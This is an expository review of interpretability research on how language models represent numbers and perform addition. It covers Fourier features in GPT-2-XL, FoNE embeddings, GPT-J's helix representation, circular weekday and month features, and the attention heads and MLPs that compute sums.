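A few waves are enough to determine the answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the five largest waves in the final logits for 15 + 93, their sum was highest at 108. An idealized case with periods 2, 2.5, 5, 10 and 520 shows why this can work. If the four short waves each have height 1 and peak at 108, they add up to 4 there, −0.69 at 107 and 109, and at most 0.81 at every other number from 99 to 117. However, they also add up to 4 at 98, 118 and every other number ending in 8, so the long wave is needed to distinguish 108 from those numbers.

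A wave of period 520 changes very little over ten numbers. If it peaks at 108, it is still at 99.3% of its full height at 98 and 118, so it can separate these candidates reliably only if it is tall or other long waves add to the difference. The peak can be anywhere between 103 and 113, though, because 108 is still the closest number ending in 8.

Zhou and colleagues checked this division of labour by removing all waves except one from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. With only the wave of period 2, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, about 97% of the answers were wrong, but the errors followed a bell curve centred on the correct answer.

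The same spikes appeared when the questions had the bare form "15,93+" and when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication instead of addition. The multiplication model reached 74.58% accuracy, and its spectrum had an additional spike near 3.3, which completes the set of harmonics of a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The waves seem to be part of how the model represents numbers in general, so their presence alone is weak evidence of how it adds.

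### Removing the long or the short waves

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the waves by removing either the long or the short ones from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, or both. They set the boundary between long and short at k = 50, a period of 10.4, which puts all four spikes among the short waves.

The filter works on a layer's output vector x before the layer adds it to the residual stream. It replaces x with the closest vector y whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves:

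minimize ‖x − y‖² subject to B·F·W·y = 0.

W is the part of the final matrix that produces the logits of the 521 numbers, F is the Fourier transform, and B selects the waves to remove. The solution is a projection that deletes the directions that produce these waves and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A high-pass filter removes the long waves (low frequencies), and a low-pass filter removes the short ones (high frequencies).

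| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.74% | – | – |
| Long (low frequency) | 5.94% | 99.12% | 35.89% |
| Short (high frequency) | 27.08% | 78.36% | 98.10% |

Removing long waves from the attention layers, or short waves from the MLPs, lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. Removing short waves from the attention layers, or long waves from the MLPs, lowers it much more. Short waves make up 211 of the 260 frequencies, so removing them deletes a larger part of each vector. But this can't explain why accuracy drops to 78.36% when they are removed from the attention layers, because removing them from the MLPs has almost no effect.

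The errors fit the same division. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model still gets the last digit right, and without the short waves in attention, it still gets the rough size right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its residue.

Attention and the MLPs specialize only partly, since removing waves from both does more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Removing the short waves lowers accuracy by 21 points when done in attention, 2 points in the MLPs, and 73 points in both. The MLPs evidently supply enough residue information to make up for much of what attention loses. Removing the long waves lowers accuracy by 64 points when done in the MLPs, 1 point in attention, and 94 points in both. Attention seems to contribute little to the approximation as long as the MLPs are intact,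 but it can partly replace them.

The filtering experiments also don't show how the model obtains the residue of the sum. An attention head in layer 40 could combine the two numbers, or it could copy a result that MLPs computed at an earlier token, such as the second number. In both cases the short waves would appear in the attention output, and removing them would cause the same errors. Zhou and colleagues identified which layers write the waves into the last token's vector, but not where the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock algorithm requires.

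### What pretraining contributes

To test whether training on addition alone would produce the waves, Zhou and colleagues trained a second GPT-2-XL on the same questions, starting from random weights. Even after 500 passes through the data, ten times as many as in fine-tuning, it reached only 94.44% accuracy. Neither its number embeddings nor its layer outputs had spikes at short periods. All its answers were within 2 of the correct one, and many of its errors were off by exactly 1. Its prediction also came from a single MLP, in layer 40, whereas many layers contribute in the fine-tuned model. The network had learned to approximate sums closely enough to be right most of the time, but it had no separate signal for the residue to correct near misses.

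The difference was greater in GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Starting from random weights and trained on the sums, it reached 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the embeddings from its pretrained version, kept them fixed during training, and again started all other weights at random. The network learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy from each of five random starting points. The layers above the embeddings therefore did not need pretraining to learn exact addition.

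It is less certain which property of the embeddings made the difference. The experiment replaced the whole table of vectors, which contains more than periodic features. For example, numbers of similar size also lie close together in it. GPT-2 uses the same table to score possible answers, so the frozen vectors may have helped at the output as well as the input. The spikes alone can't settle the question, because Fu and colleagues proved that a spike does not guarantee usable residues. To test whether the periodic features mattered, one could remove only those features from the frozen embeddings, or build embeddings that contain only periodic features. Zhou and colleagues later did the second, with an embedding called FoNE.

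### Models without fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also examined two models they had not trained themselves, GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Each prompt included four solved examples, because neither model could do the task without them. In both models, the outputs of the last 15 layers had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. This makes it unlikely that the waves in GPT-2-XL were merely a product of fine-tuning. However, they did not repeat the filtering experiments on GPT-J and Phi-2, so the evidence from these models is only correlational.

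They could not inspect the internal vectors of closed models, so they counted errors instead. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten.

| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Errors that are multiples of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 0 | 87% |

If the errors were spread evenly, only about one in ten would be a multiple of ten. The models must therefore get the last digit right far more reliably than the rest of the answer. This rules out a purely approximate method like the one used by the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, whose wrong answers are off by one or two.

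The percentages don't establish how a model finds the last digit, because a forgotten carry in column-by-column addition also gives an answer that is wrong by ten. They also cover only wrong answers, so for an accurate model they may be based on very few cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the use of Fourier features in closed models as a hypothesis.

### FoNE: building the waves in by hand

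Pretrained models learn their periodic features from text, and only for numbers that fit into one token. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, instead computed such features directly and gave them to the model as input. In Fourier Number Embedding, or FoNE, one special token represents every number, whatever its length. The model adds to this token's vector a code for the number's value x:

FoNE(x) = cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T), for T = 10, 100, 1000 and so on.

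The code has one period for each digit, including periods of 1, 0.1 and so on for digits after the decimal point. The code for 18, for example, is (0.31, −0.95) on the circle of period 10 and (0.43, 0.90) on the circle of period 100. Unlike the generalized helix, the code has no linear component, because the circle with the longest period indicates the size of the number.

To read the answer, the model takes one pair of values per digit from its final vector and compares each pair with ten points on a circle, which represent the digits 0 to 9. The closest point gives the digit. This format differs slightly from the input code. On the input circle of period 100, 18 lies at 64.8°, closer to 20 (72°) than to 10 (36°), but in the output its tens digit has to be closest to the point for 1, at 36°. Only adding the angles would sometimes round a digit up, so the network also has to learn to correct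 for the lower digits.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with about 38 million parameters from scratch and compared FoNE with three other number formats. One splits numbers into single digits, another splits them into Llama 3.2's tokens, and the third, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value.

| Format | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
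| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| Single digits | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2 tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

With plenty of training data, single digits are nearly as good as FoNE for addition, but FoNE needs much less data. On decimal addition with six-digit numbers, the network with FoNE reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 training examples, while the networks with single digits or Llama tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. With 3,200 examples, the FoNE network did better than a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters.

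These results answer part of what the frozen-embedding experiment left open by showing that a transformer can learn exact addition from periodic features alone. They don't show that GPT-2-XL uses its own features the same way, because FoNE also changes the output so that the network predicts each digit separately.

Changing the periods shows what information the network needs. Codes based on period 10 alone gave 100% accuracy on addition, and adding periods 2 and 5 brought no improvement. Codes based on period 5 alone gave less than 2%. As expected, the wrong digits were off by 5, because digits such as 2 and 7 have the same residue mod 5. Zhou and colleagues also see periods 2 and 5 in pretrained models as a safety margin, which an exactly computed code would need less.

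Matching the periods to decimal notation helps, but the match does not have to be perfect. When Zhou and colleagues used powers of 11 instead of powers of 10, the network still reached 99.99% accuracy on addition, but it took 50 passes through the data instead of 4. With powers of 7, it reached only 17.66%.

They also tried a code without waves, in which 567 becomes the three values 5, 6 and 7. Its best result on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes, and FoNE did better after 6. One reason is that transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which makes 888 and 999 almost identical in this code. FoNE avoids this because a point on a circle keeps its angle when the vector is rescaled. The comparison isn't entirely clean, since the network with plain digits also trained with a different measure of error, the numerical distance from the right digits.

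For long numbers, Zhou and colleagues split the digits into groups of five, computed a code for each group, and joined the codes into one vector. An eight-layer transformer with this input averaged 97.42% accuracy on additions of numbers with up to 60 digits, producing each answer in a single pass through the network.

The gains are smaller in models that also process ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues added a simplified version of FoNE to the existing number tokens of a Llama model with a billion parameters and trained it on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical text. Without examples in the prompt, the model then solved 59.00% of four-digit additions and 35.75% of five-digit additions, compared with 51.35% and 29.40% for a model that had the same extra training without FoNE. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small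 GPT-2 from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text, and the version with FoNE predicted new text slightly better than the versions with the other three formats.

In an independent comparison, *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on text and several kinds of calculation at once, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The model with FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Kreitner and colleagues, who propose a rival format based on binary digits, give a mathematical explanation. Addition works on each circle separately, so there is nothing to carry. In multiplication, each circle of the result depends on many circles of both factors, so a network has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply and carry them, and then turn the result back into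 angles. FoNE's 98.56% on multiplication does not contradict this, since the networks in that experiment learned only one operation and worked with factors of at most four digits.

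## GPT-J: numbers stored as a helix

FoNE's designers specified its number code in advance, whereas GPT-J learned its code from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a formula that describes GPT-J's code, without training the model further. The formula covers the vector at a single number's token, such as 15 in "15+93=". It does not cover how GPT-J gets from two such vectors to a sum.

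### Periodic and linear structure

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 359 and collected the residual stream after layer 0, the first of the model's 28 layers. They used this layer's output instead of the embeddings because earlier research had found that layer 0 matters for arithmetic. They then took the Fourier transform over the numbers and averaged its magnitude across all 4,096 coordinates. The spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as well as many large values at long periods. The period of 10 is visible even without a Fourier transform, because the similarity between the vectors for pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 rises and falls every ten numbers.

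The vectors also reflect the size of a number. The average distance between two vectors grows with the difference between their numbers, up to 99. The distance is roughly proportional to the difference for numbers below 10, but grows more slowly over the full range.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the first of these directions changes almost linearly with the number. For all 360 numbers, this relationship breaks sharply at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, and limit their formula to numbers below 100.

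### The formula and the fit

The formula for the vector h(a) at the token of the number a is

h(a) = C · B(a), with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

B(a) is a list of 2k + 1 values, one linear and two for each of the k periods. C is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 2k + 1 columns. Each column is a direction in the residual stream, and the corresponding value in B(a) determines how far to go along it. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the lists for the two numbers in the example are

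B(15) = [15, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0.59, 0.81]

B(93) = [93, −1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, −0.31, 0.95, 0.90, −0.43].

The third value, the sine of period 2, is 0 for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values carry any information.

To find C for each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark collected the vectors at the first number in their addition prompts and reduced them to 100 principal components. They used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these components from B(a), then converted the result back to 4,096 coordinates. The reduction should lose nothing, because a transformer's vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Prompts with the same wording therefore produce only 100 different vectors at the first number. For each component, the regression has to match 100 values with nine coefficients, so a close fit is not guaranteed.

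The spectrum suggested periods of 2, 5 and 10, but it was a poor guide to long periods. Large values there need not come from a circle, because a straight line or a sudden break also produces them. None of the tested waves had a period of exactly 100, since 100 does not divide 360, and the nearest had periods of 90 and 120. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because the spectrum was strong in that region. They also assumed that a model trained on decimal numbers would use a period that fits decimal notation.

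Later work on Llama 3.1 8B supports this choice of periods but suggests that the list is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for periods up to 150 to read the position of the sum at the last token. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

### Replacing a vector with its formula

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched fitted vectors into the model. For example, they replaced the vector at 22 in "22+93=" with C · B(15) in one layer and measured how much the logit of 108, the answer to the clean prompt "15+93=", rose. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts that GPT-J answers correctly. The upper reference point is an ordinary patch, which inserts the full vector from the clean run. They also tested three other substitutes of about the same size: the circles without the linear component, the first 2k + 1 principal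 components of the clean vector, and a polynomial fit with the terms a, a², a³ and so on up to the power 2k + 1.

The next table gives the results with four periods for addition and five other tasks. Each value comes from the layer where that substitute worked best.

| Task | GPT-J's accuracy | Full vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 80.5% | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
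| a − 23 | 89.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 97.8% | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 (even a) | 80.0% | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 95.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 95.6% | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full vector, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding comparison because it keeps parts of the real vector, whereas the helix replaces the vector with an idealised point. PCA keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most, so the helix's better result suggests that some directions that matter for addition in GPT-J are not among them. The polynomial probably does poorly because it can represent the size of a number very well but not its last digit.

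All substitutes worked much worse in the embeddings than after layer 0, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-J has to process numbers in that layer first.

The results for subtraction resemble those for addition, but in three of the other tasks the helix does worse than PCA. In division by 5, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. To solve x − a = 0, the model only has to repeat a, but the helix still loses about a third of the full vector's effect, so the vector must contain usable information about the number that the nine components miss. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition but that its number vectors have additional structure for other tasks.

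### Checks on the fit

A formula with enough adjustable coefficients can match unrelated data, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the predicted vectors for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than PCA. When they assigned the numbers to the vectors in random order before fitting, the "helix" had no noticeable effect on the answer, so the formula is not flexible enough to succeed with just any arrangement of the numbers. With the numbers in their usual order, the fit also worked for the second number in the prompt.

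Ablating the helix's directions from the vector at the token *a* damaged addition about as much as ablating the entire vector. Patching had indicated that the helix is nearly sufficient for addition, and the ablation indicates that it is also necessary.

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching experiment on two other models that store these numbers as single tokens. Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, solves 77.2% of the sums, and Llama 3.1 8B solves 98.0%. In both, the helix and the circles did better than PCA and the polynomial for most component counts. The evidence for a helix at the number tokens is similar in all three models, although Llama's last token fits the pattern less well.

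### How much of a helix is it?

The circles alone achieve 95% of the helix's effect on addition, so most of the evidence supports the circles rather than the line that turns them into a helix. Adding the line improves the result in five of the six tasks, but only by 0.2 to 0.5. The exception is computing *a* mod 2, where the size of *a* is irrelevant.

GPT-J may still represent size despite this small difference, because the circle of period 100 already carries much of that information. The circle completes only one turn between 0 and 99, and its sine and cosine together account for about 61% of the variation in a. The line and this circle can therefore partly replace each other in the regression. The fitted directions reflect this overlap, since most columns of C are nearly at right angles to each other, but the columns for the line and the sine of period 100 are not.

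There is a different reason to doubt the period-2 circle. Its spike in the Fourier spectrum depends on how many numbers are included. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept this period because it improved the patching results and many of the neurons important for addition respond to it.

It is also unclear how far the helix extends. Of the 360 numbers used to compute the spectrum, 260 have three digits, so the short periods are very unlikely to be limited to smaller numbers. But the spectrum is an average over all coordinates, so it can't show whether three-digit numbers use the same directions as smaller ones. The break in the first principal component shows only that one straight line does not fit both groups.

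Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared the helix with other shapes. They studied addition and multiplication in the same three models, but at the "=" token, for 108 quantities such as the two operands, the sum and the last digit of the answer. For each quantity, they scored six named shapes and a smooth cubic curve with a Bayesian measure that rewards a close fit and penalises unnecessary flexibility. The best shape in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons was a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes as the number grows. In another 230 it was a torus, which combines two circles with different periods. A plain helix was best in two comparisons and a plain circle in four.

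These results refine the helix description, since a ribbon of constant radius is a helix. The plain helix in this comparison has only one circle, and none of the candidates matches Kantamneni and Tegmark's version, which has four. One circle and a line are evidently too simple to describe the vectors at "=", but the comparison leaves open whether four circles and a line would be enough.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from the partial product 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle found for the digit may come from the partial product. They removed the directions of the related quantities and counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it then increased. By this strict criterion, 81% of the shapes came from related quantities. The last digit of the answer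 never had a shape of its own, while the operands and the sum sometimes did.

The shapes affected the answers, however. For addition in GPT-J, removing a shape's directions (at most five) lowered accuracy by 15.0 percentage points on average. Removing all the directions that a probe had found for the same quantity lowered it by 21.5 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same removals lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 6.3 points.

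### Weekdays, months and the single-direction view

The helix bears on a debate about how language models store concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model's internal vector is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. The strongest form of the hypothesis adds that every feature is one-dimensional, so a single value along its direction captures it completely. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged this form by showing that models represent weekdays and months as circles.

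Any model's vectors can be plotted in two dimensions, so a plot alone doesn't show that the two dimensions belong together. A feature is called reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, while dog breeds never occur together, since a poodle is not also a beagle. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its sine and cosine are not independent, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero at most points on the circle.

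Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. These small networks rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned collection. The team grouped similar directions and examined the vectors that each group produced. In GPT-2, three groups arranged the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, another open model, also had circles for weekdays and months.

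They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark based their patching test on an intervention by Engels and colleagues, who trained a probe to find the circle within the first five principal components at the weekday or month token. They then moved the vector to the circle's point for a different day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the complete vector for the other day or month. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle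 and found that the model uses the point's angle to determine the day.

These experiments establish that the model uses the circle to identify which day or month the prompt names. They don't establish that it reaches the answer by moving around that circle, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds months as ordinary numbers. A circle may also appear for reasons unrelated to calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. It proves that this regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle in word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often words appear together.

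The circles and the helix count against the claim that one direction is always enough to represent one concept, but they don't contradict the linear representation hypothesis as a whole. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and a model's vector can still be a sum of such features. The formula C · B(a) is also a sum, of nine directions.

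Some researchers also require that points between the known values have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a weekday's vector towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test by fitting a helix of period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then checking where 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. All of them landed roughly where the formula predicts, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95. They conclude that the helix is a continuous feature.

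Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cast doubt on the weekday evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Moving the vector steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's output in seven steps. The researchers conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states in a ring.

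They did not test numbers, but their criticism also applies to the number test. The held-out numbers were whole numbers that GPT-J had often seen in training, so the test shows that they follow the same pattern as the others, but not that a point between 92 and 93 means anything to the model. Adding whole numbers does not require such points, so the formula can describe what GPT-J uses for addition even if the helix is only a series of separate positions.

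A model can also represent numbers on a curve but use only one direction of that representation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. Its number vectors lie on a curve, but a single direction encodes each number's size for this task. An attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where 12 neurons in two MLPs do much of the comparing. The researchers then copied internal values from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. The model named 3 as the larger because the copied values encoded the position of the larger number, not the number itself. The researchers claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, since the model may have other ways of comparing numbers.

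Comparing numbers requires much less precision than adding them. If 60 is stored with an error of 2, the model can still tell that it is larger than 10, but any sum that uses it will be wrong. This may be why a single direction works for comparison, while GPT-J's addition depends heavily on the circles.

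## GPT-J: from two helices to their sum

To add 15 and 93, GPT-J has to bring together two helices that start out at different tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it does this in four steps (they number the layers from 0 to 27):

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into helix(a+b), the helix's point for the sum. A few attention heads help.
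4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few other heads, turn helix(a+b) into logits.

The patching experiments at the number tokens support the first step. The third step would make this a Clock algorithm, because copying alone doesn't add angles. The next table illustrates this for 15 + 93. It gives the cosine and sine for each circle, and its fourth column adds the coordinates of the two numbers.

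| Component | 15 | 93 | Plain total | Needed for 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 93 | 108 | 108 |
| T = 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| T = 5 | (1, 0) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.19, −0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| T = 10 | (−1, 0) | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−1.31, 0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| T = 100 | (0.59, 0.81) | (0.90, −0.43) | (1.49, 0.38) | (0.88, 0.48) |

Adding the two helices coordinate by coordinate gives the right result only for the linear component. On the circle of period 10, the sum points to 144°, half of the 288° that represents 108. The residual stream would add the helices this way if the heads wrote both into the same directions. If the heads use different directions, the helices stay separate and something still has to combine them.

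### Total, direct and indirect effect

To find the components that combine the two helices into their sum, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the outputs of attention layers, heads and MLPs at the last token. A component's total effect is how much patching it raises the logit of the clean answer.

The total effect has a direct and an indirect part. MLP 18 (the MLP in layer 18) can raise the logit of 108 directly, because the final matrix converts everything in the residual stream into logits. It can also raise that logit indirectly, by writing something that later layers use. Path patching isolates the direct effect by passing MLP 18's clean output only to the final logits, while all later components receive the corrupted version. If the logit of 108 rises by 2 in total but by only 0.5 directly, three quarters of the effect is indirect. A component that helps prepare the sum should have a mostly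 indirect effect, while one that writes the answer to the logits should have a mostly direct effect.

MLPs have the largest total effects, along with some of the earlier attention layers, and they account for most of the direct effect.

### A helix for the sum at the last token

Before examining individual parts of the model, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the last token's vector has the proposed form. They fitted it with helix(a+b) alone, which has nine components, and with a sum of helices for a, b and a+b, which has 27. They then patched in the fitted vectors and, for comparison, the first 27 principal components of the real vector.

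At some layers, helix(a+b) restored the answer better than the 27 principal components, with a third as many values. This is a strict test because helix(a+b) contains no separate information about a and b, so the prompts "15+93=" and "60+48=" receive the same vector. Where the patch works well, GPT-J therefore no longer needs the two separate numbers to produce the answer.

The fit also works well in Pythia-6.9B but noticeably less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, since the algorithm's main task is to compute the helix for the sum. But the patch tests only the result, and a network that looked up each sum in a memorized table and stored the answer in its usual number format would also have helix(a+b) at the last token.

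### Twenty attention heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked them by total effect, patched the top-ranked heads together, and chose to study the top 20, which produced 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. The top 17 were enough to reach 80%.

They expected two main kinds of head. An "a, b head" would copy the helices of the two numbers for later layers to use, and an "a+b head" would pass the helix of the sum to the logits. To sort the heads, they calculated two scores:

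score for an a, b head = (indirect effect / total effect) × (effect of helix(a, b) / effect of helix(a, b, a+b))

score for an a+b head = (direct effect / total effect) × (effect of helix(a+b) / effect of helix(a, b, a+b))

The second factor compares how much of the head's effect remains when Kantamneni and Tegmark replace its output with the named helices to how much remains with all three. A head whose effect is 90% indirect, and for which the helices of a and b do 90% as well as all three, would score 0.81 as an a, b head. Heads that score low on both measures are classed as mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to keep this group small and needed four heads in it.

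| Head type | Number | Main layers | Attends to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 11 | 9–14 (two in 16 and 18) | Tokens of a and b | Helices of a and b, mostly for later MLPs |
| a+b | 5 | 24–26 (one in 19) | Last token | Helix of a+b, for the logits |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | Tokens of a and b, and last token | All three helices, for later MLPs |

Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested the sorting by restricting every head to its assigned role. They limited each a, b head to a fitted combination of the two number helices, and each a+b head to the helix of the sum and a direct path to the logits. With these restrictions, the 20 heads retained almost 80% of the effect of their real outputs. When they also forced each of the four mixed heads into one of the pure roles, 70% remained.

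The mixed heads are the only heads that might help build helix(a+b) in the third step, since they receive input from both the a, b heads and earlier MLPs. If most of the attention heads' effect remains without any mixed heads, as the second result indicates, the MLPs probably do most of the building. The heads also seem to do little multiplying, because the fitted output of an a, b head is a sum of one term for a and one for b.

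An independent experiment by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gives some support to the copying step. They first replaced the vector at each token with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place, which removes any information about the other numbers. For the next few layers, they let information from the other tokens reach only the last token. After that, the model had to finish the sum using the last token alone. In GPT-J, they settled on nine layers for the first stage and eight for the second, from layer 9 to layer 16. Those eight layers contain all but a few of the heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark identified as copying the numbers.

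The restricted network solved 64.7% of the additions that the full GPT-J solves. For these sums, the last token evidently doesn't depend on a partial result computed at the second number's token. The filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL had left this question open. The remaining third may depend on such results or on later transfers, since GPT-J has copying heads in layers up to 18. Mamidanna and colleagues also found no sharp boundary in GPT-J between settings that preserve addition and those that destroy it, so the window from 9 to 16 is approximate.

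### MLPs that build and MLPs that read

The MLPs matter more, and there are only 28 of them, so Kantamneni and Tegmark set a stricter threshold. Patching eleven MLPs achieved 95% of the effect of patching all 28. These eleven are in layers 14 to 27, except for layers 15, 24 and 25.

Two measurements divide the eleven MLPs into an earlier and a later group. When helix(a+b) replaces an MLP's output, the share of the MLP's total effect that remains rises from layer 14 to layer 18 and falls from layer 19 on. The ratio of direct to total effect is low up to layer 18 and higher afterwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14, 16, 17 and 18 build the helix of the sum and that the seven later ones translate it into logits.

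Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found similar timing with another method. They trained linear probes to read the answer from GPT-J's vectors at every position and layer. The probes succeeded only at the last token, from layer 17 on. This is roughly where the four building MLPs should have completed most of the helix, although the probes would have worked with any linearly readable format, not just a helix.

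### What the neurons receive

Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs of individual neurons to see what the MLPs respond to, which an MLP's output doesn't show. A neuron's input, or preactivation, is the single number it computes from the residual stream before applying the nonlinear function.

GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Attribution patching instead estimates each neuron's total effect from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in the neuron. When all but the 4,587 highest-ranking neurons (1%) were set to their average values, GPT-J still answered 80% of the test prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the 4,587 neurons are in the eleven MLPs that patching had already identified.

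Setting certain neurons to their average values increased the correct answer's logit on average but made the model less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the increase comes from only some prompts, so they chose their neurons by accuracy.

When they plotted a neuron's input for every pair of numbers, the plots showed regular stripes and grids, since the inputs rise and fall periodically with a, b and a+b. The most common periods in a+b were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same four as in the helix. They modelled the input N of each neuron as

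N(a, b) = Σ c(t)·t + Σ c(T,t)·cos(2π(t − d(T,t))/T), summed over t = a, b, a+b and T = 2, 5, 10, 100.

The first sum contains three linear terms. The second contains twelve waves, each with a height c and an offset d, the number at which the wave peaks. The formula has 27 adjustable values to match the neuron's input for up to 10,000 pairs of numbers.

Two invented neurons illustrate the terms. The early neuron has a wave of period 10 in a, with offset 5, and another in b, with offset 3. The late neuron has one wave of period 10 in a+b, with offset 8. All waves have height 1.

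| Prompt | Input of the early neuron | Input of the late neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 + 92 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 10 + 98 | −2 | 1 |

All three prompts have the answer 108. The late neuron receives the same input each time, so it can raise the logits of numbers ending in 8. The early neuron responds to the last digits of the two numbers separately, and its input swings from one extreme to the other even though the sum stays the same. An MLP of such neurons can produce helix(a+b) only if their nonlinear functions and output weights combine many responses into a pattern that depends on the sum alone.

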